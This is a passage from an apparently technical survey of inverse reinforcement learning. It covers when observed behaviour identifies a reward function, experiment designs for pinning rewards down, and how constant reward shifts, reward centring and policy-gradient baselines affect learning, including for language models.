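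The normalisation would have been harmless if replacing had cost the same in both states. Setting the reference reward to zero would then have subtracted the same constant from every reward, which doesn't change the optimal behaviour in any environment. An economist who sets it to zero therefore needs a reason to believe that the reference action earns the same reward in every state, and can't justify the choice just by calling it a convention.

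Whether this matters depends on the prediction. A tax of 1 on engine replacements would change the rewards by a known amount without changing how engines age, so both columns would give the same prediction. According to Rawat and Rust, a main reason economists estimate preferences is to predict the effects of policies without close precedents. Some of those policies change only rewards, while others also change what happens after each action.

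Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove a more general version of the rule in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The observer chooses a reference policy and fixes its average reward in each state at any known number, not necessarily zero. An observer who knows what replacements cost can fix the reward for replacing at −1 for a new engine and −5 for an aged one, which recovers the whole true column and the correct prediction of 73%. The extra information must come from a source other than the owner's choices, such as price lists or data that include recorded rewards.

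### Choosing a reward without a reference action

Setting V to zero everywhere gives the simplest reward in the set, r(s, a) = log π(a | s). Direct preference optimisation similarly uses the logarithm of a language model's probabilities as a reward. For the van, the log-probability reward is −0.89 for keeping a new engine and −0.53 for replacing it. If engines never aged, this reward would predict that the owner keeps a new one 41% of the time, the same as before.

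This reward contains no information beyond the observed behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting rewards of this form with a common IRL method is equivalent to fitting the choice probabilities directly, even with limited data. That is fine for copying the agent in the same environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that copying an agent doesn't require the inferred preferences to match its real ones, but understanding it does.

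Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-probability reward still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. This holds because every reward in the set differs from the true one only by shaping. For an owner who starts with an aged engine, the value of always keeping the engine is 2 higher than the value of always replacing it under the true reward, the normalised reward and the log-probability reward.

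The same reasoning covers an agent that loses some of its options, for example because a platform removes a product. All rewards in the set predict the same new behaviour and the same gain or loss. Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to compute confidence intervals for these quantities without assuming a particular formula for the reward. This seems the safest way to deal with the ambiguity, because nobody has to choose a reward, but it doesn't work for questions about new dynamics.

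Adversarial IRL is a 2017 method intended to learn the right choice from data. Like the adversarial imitation methods described earlier, it trains a classifier, but with a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). Here g is meant to become the reward and h the part due to shaping. Kang shows that even perfect training only recovers log π(a | s), which an observer could estimate by counting choices. The split into g and h gives the reward only when all four of these conditions hold: the reward depends on the state alone, transitions aren't random, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact solution.

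### Planning with the whole set

Someone who has to act in a new environment can also plan with many candidate rewards at once, for example by choosing the policy with the highest average value over all of them. Since value is a dot product, this average equals the policy's value under the candidates' average reward, called the reward centroid. Planning with the centroid is no harder than planning with any single reward. A more cautious planner would choose the policy whose worst-case value is highest.

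Suppose a planner acts for the hiker after the car park starts to allow overnight stays. The lake is worth 0 and the summit 0.3, but the car park's reward could be anything. An unlimited range has no average, so the planner has to assume limits. The table shows the best plan under two assumptions about those limits. When the planner averages, it treats all rewards between the limits as equally likely.

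| Assumed reward of the car park | Best on average | Best in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between −1 and 1 | Summit | Summit |
| Between −1 and 2 | Car park | Summit |

In the first row, the car park is worth 0 on average, less than the summit's 0.3. Raising the upper limit to 2 raises the average to 0.5, so a planner that uses the centroid now stays at the car park. The worst case is −1 in both rows, so the cautious planner always goes to the summit. If the hiker values the car park at 2, the cautious planner gets 1.7 less reward per step than it would by staying. The hiker's past walks are equally consistent with both assumptions, so the limits need some other justification.

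## How can an observer identify the class from behaviour?

An observer can watch the same person in more tasks until only one equivalence class fits, instead of planning with every reward that fits one environment. This takes surprisingly few tasks if the observer can choose them. The method of Amin and colleagues varies the task reward to find the point where the person's choice changes, as in the earlier examples with a bonus or a penalty on B.

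### Staying or leaving

The observer picks a reference state, whose reward is zero by convention, and uses the same environment in every task. In each other state, one action lets the person stay and the other moves them to the reference state for good. Staying in s is worth θ(s) + R(s) per step, and leaving is worth zero. So θ(s) is at least −R(s) if the person stays and at most −R(s) if they leave.

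At first the observer knows only that θ(s) lies between −1 and 1. Choosing R(s) so that −R(s) falls in the middle of the remaining range halves that range with every task. With A as the reference state, the reward of B in the three-state example is 0.2, and the search for it goes as follows:

| Task | Task reward on B | Value of staying in B | Choice | θ(B) lies between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
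| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | stay | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | leave | 0 and 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.05 | leave | 0 and 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.125 | 0.075 | stay | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.188 | 0.013 | stay | 0.188 and 0.25 |
| 6 | −0.219 | −0.019 | leave | 0.188 and 0.219 |
| 7 | −0.203 | −0.003 | leave | 0.188 and 0.203 |

The midpoint of the last range is 0.195, which is less than 0.005 from the true value. After k tasks, the midpoint of the range is at most 2⁻ᵏ from the true value, or about 0.008 when k = 7.

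The same seven tasks also measure C. Each state leads only to itself or to the reference state, so the person's choice in B doesn't affect the choice in C, and the observer can run a separate search in every state at once. Seven tasks therefore bring all errors below 0.01, however many states there are.

With two actions and 11 or more states, no method can guarantee errors of at most 0.01 in |S| − 1 rewards between −1 and 1 from only six tasks. There are 2^|S| policies, so six tasks have at most 2^(6|S|) different outcomes. The observer needs at least 100^(|S|−1) different answers to guarantee that accuracy, which is more than six tasks can provide.

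Seven tasks can still require a lot of observation, because each one includes a decision in every state. With 3,001 states, the observer has to learn 21,000 decisions. The search also relies on every decision being correct. If the person errs only when the two options differ by less than δ, the final error grows by at most δ. But if the person carelessly left B in the first task, the estimate would be permanently restricted to negative numbers.

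### Searching without task rewards

Amin and Singh had no task rewards to vary, so their 2016 method measures every state against the person's own best and worst states. It first finds those two with knockout tournaments. To find the best state, the observer divides the states into pairs and builds an environment where the person can stay in a state or switch to its partner. One experiment shows which state the person prefers in every pair, which halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

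In the second stage, the observer offers the person a choice, in every remaining state, between staying there and a gamble on the best and worst states. As in the proof about scale, the probability that makes the two options equally good determines the state's canonical reward. The observer finds this probability by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in.

With d states and an allowed error of ε, the tournaments take about log d experiments and the gambles about log(1/ε), so the total is O(log(d/ε)). For 1,000 states and an error below 0.01, that means ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and six rounds of gambles, or 26 compared with seven. (The tournaments could share experiments, since the losers of the first round are the only candidates needed for the worst state. That would bring the total down to 16.)

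### Choosing the next maze

Few observers can build whatever environment they like. Someone who studies a mouse can move the walls of its maze but can't make a step from one corner lead to the opposite one. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. The observer keeps track of all reward functions that fit the behaviour so far, then picks the available environment in which the next experiment would eliminate the largest volume of this set in the worst case.

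The greedy rule works fairly well because experiments have diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment never eliminates more if the observer runs it later. Amin and Singh use this to prove that if the best strategy is guaranteed to eliminate a certain volume with n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume after n · ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the starting volume.

Volume is a poor guide to the error in individual rewards, however. A box in 100 dimensions loses 99% of its volume if each side becomes 4.5% shorter. So we can't learn much about a maze with 100 squares from the guarantee alone, and Amin and Singh's simulations are better evidence.

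The experiments used 10 × 10 grids and γ = 0.8. One random square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. The greedy rule was approximate, comparing ten random mazes at each step using 1,000 sampled reward functions. Two other rules picked mazes at random, one including each wall half the time and the other producing more varied layouts. The error is the largest mistake in any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

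| How the observer chose mazes | Number of mazes | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy rule | 25 | 0.27 |
| Greedy rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| Better of the two random rules | 25 | 0.97 |
| One maze, with the best maze and setting | 1 | above 5 |

An error of 0.97 is not very good, since missing one of the five small rewards completely would give an error of 1. The random rules also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information. For the last row, Amin and Singh tried 100 mazes with ten settings of the penalty on large rewards, and even the best combination got the reward of some square wrong by more than half of the largest reward.

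No maze can reveal the scale or the constant without task rewards, so these errors also depend on how the method picks one reward function from those that fit. The method makes rewards as large as the limits allow, and the upper limit of 10 was also the true maximum. Its penalty on the total size of the rewards favours a constant that puts the median at zero, which was correct because 94 of the 100 squares had a reward of zero. All the rules had these advantages, so the comparison between them is fair, but an observer who didn't know the right limit would have larger errors.

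### When someone else chooses the tasks

Most data don't come from experiments. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, which they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Researchers fitted it to 110 million Google Maps trips that travellers chose for their own reasons.

Amin and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks, which may even come from an adversary. The learner proposes a policy for each task and sees a demonstration only after a mistake, meaning a policy worse than the person's by more than ε.

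The learner keeps an ellipsoid (an ellipse in any number of dimensions) that contains every reward function still possible, and it acts as if the centre were the true one. In the three-state example, with A as the reference state, the rewards of B and C lie in a square, and the smallest ellipse around it is a circle centred at (0, 0). If the first task has no task reward, staying in A and leaving it are equally good under the reward function at the centre, so the learner may propose leaving. Leaving loses the person 0.114, which counts as a mistake if ε = 0.1, so the person demonstrates staying.

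An agent that leaves spends 4/7 of the time in B and 2/7 in C, so the learner now knows that 4θ(B) + 2θ(C) is negative. This rules out the half of the circle on one side of a line through its centre. The smallest ellipse around the other half has 77% of the circle's area and is centred at (−0.42, −0.21).

The same thing happens after every mistake. Let c be the centre, η* the occupancy of the person's policy and η̂ that of the learner's. The person's policy is better by more than ε under θ + R but no better under c + R. Subtracting one from the other removes the task reward:

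(θ − c) · (η* − η̂) > ε.

The true θ therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. With d unknown rewards, one fewer than the number of states, cutting along this plane multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). But the learner never rules out any reward function within ε/2 of the true one, so the volume can't shrink forever. Comparing the first volume with the smallest possible one shows that the learner makes at most

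2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For ε = 0.01, this is 76 mistakes with three states but about 164,000 with 100 states. The limit holds however many tasks there are and however many policies each one allows. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, d is the number of features, so the limit can be modest even when there are very many states.

Some of these mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose an adversary offers the learner a choice between the reference state and one other state at a time, and sets the task reward so that either is equally likely to be better. Any learner then errs about half the time, and each answer halves the range of possible rewards for just one state. Amin and colleagues use this argument to prove that an adversary can force any learner to make Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes on average, meaning at least a fixed multiple of d log(1/ε). With 100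 states and ε = 0.01, their proof gives a lower bound of about 120 mistakes.

The two limits differ by a factor of about d, so a better algorithm may exist. The seven-task search also needs about d log(1/ε) single decisions. It seems to beat the lower limit only when whole demonstrations are counted instead, because each demonstration provides information about every state.

### Few mistakes without identification

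A learner can stop making mistakes long before it has identified the reward. In the example above, the centre moved to (−0.42, −0.21) after one mistake. If the same task comes back every day, the learner proposes staying in A each time and is never wrong again. But its estimate still puts B 0.42 below A, when the person prefers B by 0.2. The learner would correct this error only after a task where the difference affected the best choice.

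Amin and colleagues prove a partial converse. If no task could make the learner err again, however it breaks ties, then its estimate is within ε of the truth in every state. To see why, let the task reward be −c, which makes the learner indifferent between all policies. If its estimate for some state is off by more than ε, then in a choice between that state and the reference state, one option is worse by more than ε, and the learner might pick it. A learner that can't choose its tasks can't check whether it has reached this point.

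So far the person has demonstrated a whole policy, but people more often show a single run, which can mislead because of luck. Amin and colleagues let the person start the run from the state where the learner went wrong, since a run from the beginning might never reach that state. The learner averages over a batch of mistakes before it updates the ellipsoid. The limit on mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε², which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

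### One environment with many task rewards

An observer may be able to change the incentives but not the environment, as when an employer pays bonuses without rebuilding the factory. The previous section gave the number of directions of the reward that stay hidden in this case. Amin and colleagues also measure how well the observer can see the other directions.

Their diversity score starts from a table of the occupancy vectors of all policies, without the reference state. After subtracting the average vector, it takes the dth largest singular value of the table, which measures how much the policies differ in the direction where they differ least. If this score is zero, some direction stays hidden besides the constant. If it is positive, suitable task rewards bring the error in every state down to at most

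ε · √((K − 1)/2) / score,

where K is the number of policies in the table.

In the three-state environment, the only policies are staying in A and going round the loop. These give two vectors, which can differ in only one direction, so the score is zero. If the agent can also stay in B, the table has a third column, the score is 0.23, and the error is at most 4.3 times ε.

K can be enormous in larger environments, but the result also holds for any selection of policies, so one can choose a few very different ones. The theorem only guarantees that suitable task rewards and ways of breaking ties exist, which is a more serious limitation. In the proof, the learner is indifferent between all policies and happens to propose the worst one, which nobody could arrange without knowing θ.

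### Two discount factors, or two environments

All these methods rely on observing a person who always picks a best action. For soft-optimal people, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that two observations can be enough, even if rewards depend on the action.

The van owner from the previous section has γ = 0.5 and keeps new engines 41% of the time. The true rewards were 0 for keeping a new engine, −1 for replacing a new one, −2 for keeping an aged one and −5 for replacing an aged one.

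Suppose a second owner has the same rewards but considers only the current year (γ = 0). This owner keeps new engines 73% of the time and aged ones 95%. The log odds of keeping are 1 and 3, so the reward for keeping a new engine must be 1 higher than for replacing it, and the reward for keeping an aged engine must be 3 higher.

The first owner's log odds of keeping a new engine are −0.355. This must equal the immediate advantage of 1 plus half the difference in value between having an aged engine and a new one next year, so the difference is −2.71. Putting it into the formula for soft-optimal rewards gives 0, −1, −2 and −5, plus an unknown constant. These rewards give the right prediction for engines that never age, whereas setting the reward for replacing to zero gave the wrong one.

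In general, each observation on its own leaves the value function open. Let w and w̃ be changes to the two value functions that leave both the observed behaviour and the agreement between the two rewards intact. They have to satisfy

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action,

where γ̃ and Ẽ refer to the second observation. If this forces w or w̃ to be constant, the paper calls the pair of decision problems value-distinguishing, and the reward is identified up to a constant.

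With n states and k actions, this is a system of kn linear equations in 2n unknowns. Constant functions always solve it, so its rank is at most 2n − 1, and the condition holds exactly when the rank reaches that number. Two actions give 2n equations, which can be enough. If actions don't affect the next state in either environment, every w has a matching w̃, so the rank is too low whatever the discount factors are.

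The equations may also be solvable in principle but useless in practice. If the owners had discount factors of 0.5 and 0.49, they would behave almost alike, and small errors in the percentages would cause large errors in the rewards. The paper suggests checking the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. (The smallest is always zero because of the constant.)

Two people who share a reward function and differ only in patience may be hard to find. An observer could instead watch one owner before and after the release of the engine that never ages, or watch an owner who faces a deadline. An owner who gives up the van after a known number of years, and gains nothing from its final condition, behaves in the last year like the owner with γ = 0. The paper proves that a deadline is enough if the reward stays the same over time, the person can reach every state by the last decision,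 and different sequences of actions divide the time between states in n independent ways. For the van, two years are enough.

If rewards depend only on the state and transitions aren't random, one can draw a single environment to check whether a soft-optimal person's behaviour identifies their reward up to a constant. It does exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state leads to both under different actions, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the three-state environment, A leads to both A and B, but no state leads to both C and another state. C is therefore not linked to the others, which agrees with the earlier finding that behaviour in that environment leaves more than a constant undetermined.

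### Rewards that change over time

The deadline argument fails if the person's preferences may change over time, because each step then has its own reward and its own free numbers, so an observer has to assume something about how the preferences change. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) assume that a soft-optimal agent's reward changes as few times as possible while still explaining the agent's behaviour.

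The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. It extends the current period for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new period. No explanation can have fewer changes, because, counting back from the end, the nth change in any explanation comes no earlier than the algorithm's nth change.

(The published proof has a gap. It has to show that the choice of reward for a later period can't shorten an earlier one, and for this it alters the reward of a single step, which would no longer be unchanging. Adding the same potential shaping to every step of the period repairs the argument.)

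Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid over 50 steps, with five changes at random times and ten different reward functions. The algorithm found all the changes when it was given the exact choice probabilities. Estimating them from runs of the agent took a lot of data. The score in the table is 1 if the periods are exactly right and about 0 for random guesses.

| Runs observed | Score | Changes found |
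| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

With less data, more reward functions fit, so the algorithm returns a simpler history than the true one. Most results in this section assume that an observer knows a policy exactly, and the figures show how much this assumption matters, even in a grid with only 25 states.

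Even the right number of changes may not determine the reward. For instance, a period that lasts one step leaves one free number per state. A second method by Shehab and colleagues instead looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible, without requiring the features to be specified in advance. They learned rewards in one grid and used them to predict optimal behaviour in the same grid with added barriers. The average log-likelihood was −1.252, close to the −1.250 of the true reward. Copying the old behaviour scored −1.285, and two earlier IRL methods scored lower still. The true rewards in this test combined only two features, so the results show how much the method's assumption helps when it is correct.

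### Learning the environment instead

Throughout this section, the observer has needed to know the transition probabilities. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* covers the reverse problem, where the rewards are known and the transition probabilities are not, and examines which environments have the same optimal actions for every reward.

Suppose there are two states, and in each one a cautious action leaves the state with probability 0.25 and a bold action leaves it with probability 0.75. In a second environment, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. With γ = 0.5, both environments have the same optimal actions for every reward that depends on the state and action. The bold action raises the chance of leaving by 0.5 in the first environment and by 0.4 in the second. But an agent following the same policy moves less often in the second environment, so the advantage of being in the better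 state lasts longer and the difference in value between the states is 1.25 times as large. The two effects cancel because 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5.

The paper proves that all such pairs have this form. There has to be an invertible matrix L, with rows that sum to 1, that turns the values in the first environment into those in the second. If P(s, a) and Q(s, a) are the rows of transition probabilities in the two environments, then

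Q(s, a) = [ P(s, a) + (L(s) − e(s))/γ ] L⁻¹,

where L(s) is the row of L for state s, and e(s) has a 1 for state s and 0 elsewhere. With n states, m actions in each and no probability equal to zero, mn(n − 1) numbers describe the environment, and n(n − 1) of them stay hidden. In the example, that is two out of four.

An observer can learn more about the environment from optimal behaviour when rewards also depend on the next state. Suppose the bold action gives a reward of 1 if the agent leaves its state and 0 otherwise, while the cautious action always gives 0.6. The bold action's average reward is then 0.75 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, so the optimal action differs between them. The paper proves that optimal behaviour under such rewards determines every transition probability in states with at least two actions. If rewards depend only on the state, the observer in this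 example can learn only that the agent leaves more often with the bold action than with the cautious one.

A richer class of rewards makes the environment easier to identify, because it gives an observer more ways to test it, but it makes the reward harder to identify because there is more to find out about the person. When the environment is known, one number in the reward stays hidden if rewards depend on states, and one number per state stays hidden if they depend on transitions.

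These results assume that the optimal actions are known for every reward in the class. Nobody has yet shown how many well-chosen rewards would be enough, and the paper lists this as an open problem.

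## Does the constant matter while an agent is still learning?

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but an agent that is still learning doesn't know it yet. The agent starts with guesses about how much reward to expect and corrects them as rewards come in, so the first rewards can look good or bad depending on those guesses. Someone who moves to a new town expecting every restaurant to be excellent will try many of them, while someone who expects them all to be terrible may keep going back to the first decent one.

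### A shift in reward is a shift in starting values

Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted total reward (without the factor 1 − γ) for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent gets a reward r and arrives in s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and α is the learning rate. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error.

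Now add c to every reward. Let k = c/(1 − γ), and write each estimate as Q = Q° + k. The error becomes

r + c + γ(max Q° + k) − (Q° + k) = r + γ max Q° − Q° + [c − (1 − γ)k],

and the last bracket is zero. Q° therefore changes exactly as it would under the original rewards. Subtracting k from every estimate doesn't change which action looks best, so adding c to every reward has the same effect as lowering all the initial values by c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a shift of −0.5 is the same as raising the initial values by 50.

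In the three-state environment with γ = 0.5 and a bonus of 0.4 on B, the best policy is always to leave A. Suppose an agent starts with all estimates at zero, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and happens to stay in A the first time. The reward of 0.5 raises the estimate for staying above zero, while the estimate for leaving is still zero, so the agent never leaves. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying gives −0.5, so its estimate drops below zero and the agent tries leaving next. It keeps switching to whichever action looks better and eventually settles on leaving. Starting all estimates at 2 under the original rewards would produce the same behaviour. The best policy is worth only 1.23 from A, so an action the agent has rarely tried still looks better than it is.

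Wiewiora proved the more general result in 2003. Given the same experience, a learner that receives potential shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates in each state s. The proof is by induction. If the two learners' estimates have changed by the same amounts so far, the Φ terms in the second learner's starting estimates add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its next error, and the shaping reward adds the same amount to the first learner's. The two also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates within a state. Always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so except for occasional random actions, and the Boltzmann rule all meet this condition.

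A potential can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still make learning very slow. Wiewiora points out that when the task is to reach a goal, an agent whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. With optimistic initial values and no randomness, the agent needs only polynomial time.

These results are for estimates stored in a table. The calculation for a constant also works for a neural network if we treat k as a fixed number subtracted from the network's output. But correcting a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so untried actions may stop looking good before the agent tries them.

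### Negative shifts for exploration, positive shifts for caution

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, used the constant to influence how an agent learns. A negative shift makes untried actions look good, which helps an agent that can explore, while a positive shift makes them look bad, which helps in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recorded steps. If an offline learner overrates an action missing from the data, it can't correct the mistake by trying the action.

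The offline learning experiments added a constant to the rewards given to two existing algorithms, BCQ and CQL, which already discourage unfamiliar actions. Each dataset had 10,000 steps from simulated robots. The exploration experiments used a human-shaped robot (Humanoid), a small car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and four small mazes.

| Setting | Shift | Result compared with no shift |
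| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline, BCQ | +8, +20 or +50 | Better with all three |
| Offline, CQL, one-legged robot, medium-quality data | +1 | Better, but larger shifts did worse than +1 |
| Offline, CQL, two-legged robot, medium-quality data | +8 or +50 | Better, especially with +50 |
| Exploration, Humanoid | −5 | Final score about 60% higher |
| Exploration, Humanoid | +5 | Slower learning and a lower final score |
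| Exploration, car and mazes | −0.5 | Better exploration |

The equivalence also explained why a popular exploration method did badly. Random network distillation pays the agent a bonus for unfamiliar states and actions. At first everything is unfamiliar, so the bonus starts at 1 everywhere, which amounts to a positive shift in the reward. Sun and colleagues found that DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, did worse with this bonus than without it. When they subtracted 1 or 1.5 from the bonus, so that it was never positive, DQN did better with the bonus than without it.

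In another experiment, they trained three value networks on the same experience with shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picked one at random to guide the policy. This beat TD3, the algorithm it was built on, in all five robot tasks. It also beat three networks without shifts in most of the tasks, so the gain didn't come only from having more networks.

The best size of shift varied a lot between tasks, and Sun and colleagues say there is no theory yet for choosing it. In the car and maze tasks, shifts between −1 and −2.5 worked well with the bonus, but much larger ones slowed learning. These tasks also end when the agent reaches the goal, so a negative shift penalises every step before the end as well as raising the initial values. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal quickly, so the penalty probably helps, but its effect is hard to separate from that of exploration.

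### Subtracting the average reward

Even if nobody adds a constant on purpose, most reward functions have an average that isn't zero, and an agent with a discount factor close to 1 has to learn very large values because of it. Naik and colleagues start from a decomposition that goes back to David Blackwell's work in 1962. If a policy's long-run average reward r(π) doesn't depend on where it starts, its value from a state s is

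V(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + e(s),

where h(s) measures how much better or worse than average it is to start in s, and e(s) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Only the first term grows without limit, and it is the same for every state.

For example, an agent that always leaves A in the three-state environment, without the bonus, has an average reward of 0.3:

| γ | r(π)/(1 − γ) | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
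| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 30.07 | 29.67 | 30.27 |
| 0.999 | 300 | 300.07 | 299.67 | 300.27 |

The differences in value between states hardly change, but at γ = 0.999 a 0.2% error in one state's value is as large as the biggest difference. The agent also has to learn the 300 in each state's value separately.

Reward centring removes most of this term by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. By the equivalence above, this is like starting all the values at about r(π)/(1 − γ), close to where they will end up.

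The simplest estimate is a running average of past rewards. That can be wrong for Q-learning, because the agent learns about the best policy while following another, such as one that sometimes explores. Naik and colleagues therefore also adjust the estimate by a small multiple of the TD error. If the estimate is off by k, all values are off by k/(1 − γ), which slows learning but doesn't change which action is best.

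In one experiment, a Q-learning agent accepted or rejected jobs for a group of servers, earning a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each job it accepted. Its performance got worse as γ approached 1, but not when the rewards were centred. At γ = 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without centring and 0.51 with it. The values at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 imply an average reward of about 2.7, so the uncentred values at γ = 0.999 should have reached about 2,700. They were probably only halfway there when training stopped.

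Naik and colleagues also added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently depending on the constant, while Q-learning with centred rewards learned at about the same rate each time. They warn against centring in tasks that can end, for the reason given in the earlier section on those tasks.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 15 simulated robot tasks and four standard algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO). Adding 100 to every reward severely hurt performance in most cases. In a task where a four-legged robot has to run, DDPG and TD3 did worse than random behaviour, and PPO lost 63% of its advantage over random behaviour. Subtracting 100 had similar effects, so a very large negative shift does not simply produce more of the useful exploration that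 Sun and colleagues found.

Centring completely removed the harm from the added constant. It also improved performance with the original rewards, by an average of 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. The SAC average is misleading because it comes mostly from one swimming task, where performance improved by 2,273%. The average improvement over the other 14 tasks was about 7%.

High discount factors still hurt performance in many of these tasks, though much less than without centring. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), which centres rewards with a running average, also found a decline in some tasks. The constant is therefore only part of why high discount factors are difficult. The running average worked better than Wan and colleagues expected, but adjusting by the TD error worked better still. A third method, which used the values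 of selected reference states, helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

In a table, the TD error equals the change in the value estimate divided by the learning rate. Rojas and Lee (2026) show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* that the two quantities differ in neural networks, and that the difference grows as networks become larger and more nonlinear. The choice between them when updating the average reward can affect how well the agent performs.

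Without discounting, an uncentred estimate may never settle. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) gives an example with one state, one action and a reward of 1, in which the estimate grows without limit, though more and more slowly. The best action stays the same when all estimates rise together like this, but the paper still recommends an algorithm that centres them because unbounded growth is undesirable in practice.

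### Baselines in policy gradients

Some algorithms change the policy directly, without estimating the value of each action. The simplest of these policy-gradient methods is REINFORCE, which developers also use to train language models. It samples an action a and moves the policy's parameters by a multiple of

(r − b) ∇ log π(a).

The gradient ∇ log π(a) is the direction that makes a more probable, and b is a number called the baseline. If b doesn't depend on the action, it has no effect on the average update, because the average of ∇ log π(a) over the policy's own actions is

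Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

Adding a constant to every reward is the same as lowering the baseline by that constant, so it doesn't change the average update either, but it does change how much individual updates vary. Suppose an agent goes to A for a reward of 0.5 or to B for 0.7, each with probability 1/2, and its only parameter is the log odds of choosing B. The gradient of the log probability of its choice is 0.5 when it chooses B and −0.5 when it chooses A.

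| | Update after B | Update after A | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rewards, no baseline | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 100 added to both rewards | 50.35 | −50.25 | 0.05 | 50.3 |
| Original rewards, baseline of 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Bringing the standard error down to the size of the average update takes 36 samples with the original rewards and about a million with 100 added.

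*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that, under suitable conditions, the baseline that minimizes variance is the expected reward for the prompt. Developers can estimate it by having the language model write several responses to the same prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes two methods that do this. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Both cancel any offset f(x) that a reward model adds to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x. GRPO's division also cancels the scale of the rewards, separately for each prompt.

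How much the baseline matters depends on the rest of the training setup. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), a policy trained with plain REINFORCE repeatedly lost its high reward, and a baseline made this much rarer. The baseline mattered much less when the algorithm adapted the size of its steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group average with a fixed baseline of 0 or 1 when training on science questions. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0, so the model learned only from correct answers with a baseline of 0 and only from wrong answers with a baseline of 1. Both did about as well as the group average, as expected with large batches. An earlier study by Zhu and colleagues found that learning only from wrong answers was better on mathematics questions.

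### When the data come from an older policy

Generating new responses after every update takes a lot of compute, so developers often reuse responses from an older version of the model. The average of ∇ log π(a) over actions sampled from another policy is generally not zero, so the baseline affects the average update too.

Suppose the agent above still chooses A and B equally often, but learns from an older policy that chose A 90% of the time. The average update is

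0.1 × 0.5 × (0.7 − b) − 0.9 × 0.5 × (0.5 − b) = −0.19 + 0.4b.

This is negative without a baseline, so the agent moves towards A, the worse choice, because the data contain A so often. Using the data's average reward of 0.52 as the baseline makes it 0.018, so the agent moves towards B.

Subtracting the data's average reward doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the older policy chose among three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.58. If the policy has a separate parameter for each option, each parameter changes in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage over the average. That product is 0.132 for the first option and 0.042 for the second, so the agent ends up with the first option, although the second is better.

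Negative rewards cause another problem when a model learns from old data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) considers responses with a reward of 1 or −1. A model that learns from its own responses soon produces fewer bad ones, but old data always contains them, and each update pushes the model further away from them until its behaviour breaks down. A baseline can prevent this by giving bad responses less weight, though the model then learns less from them.

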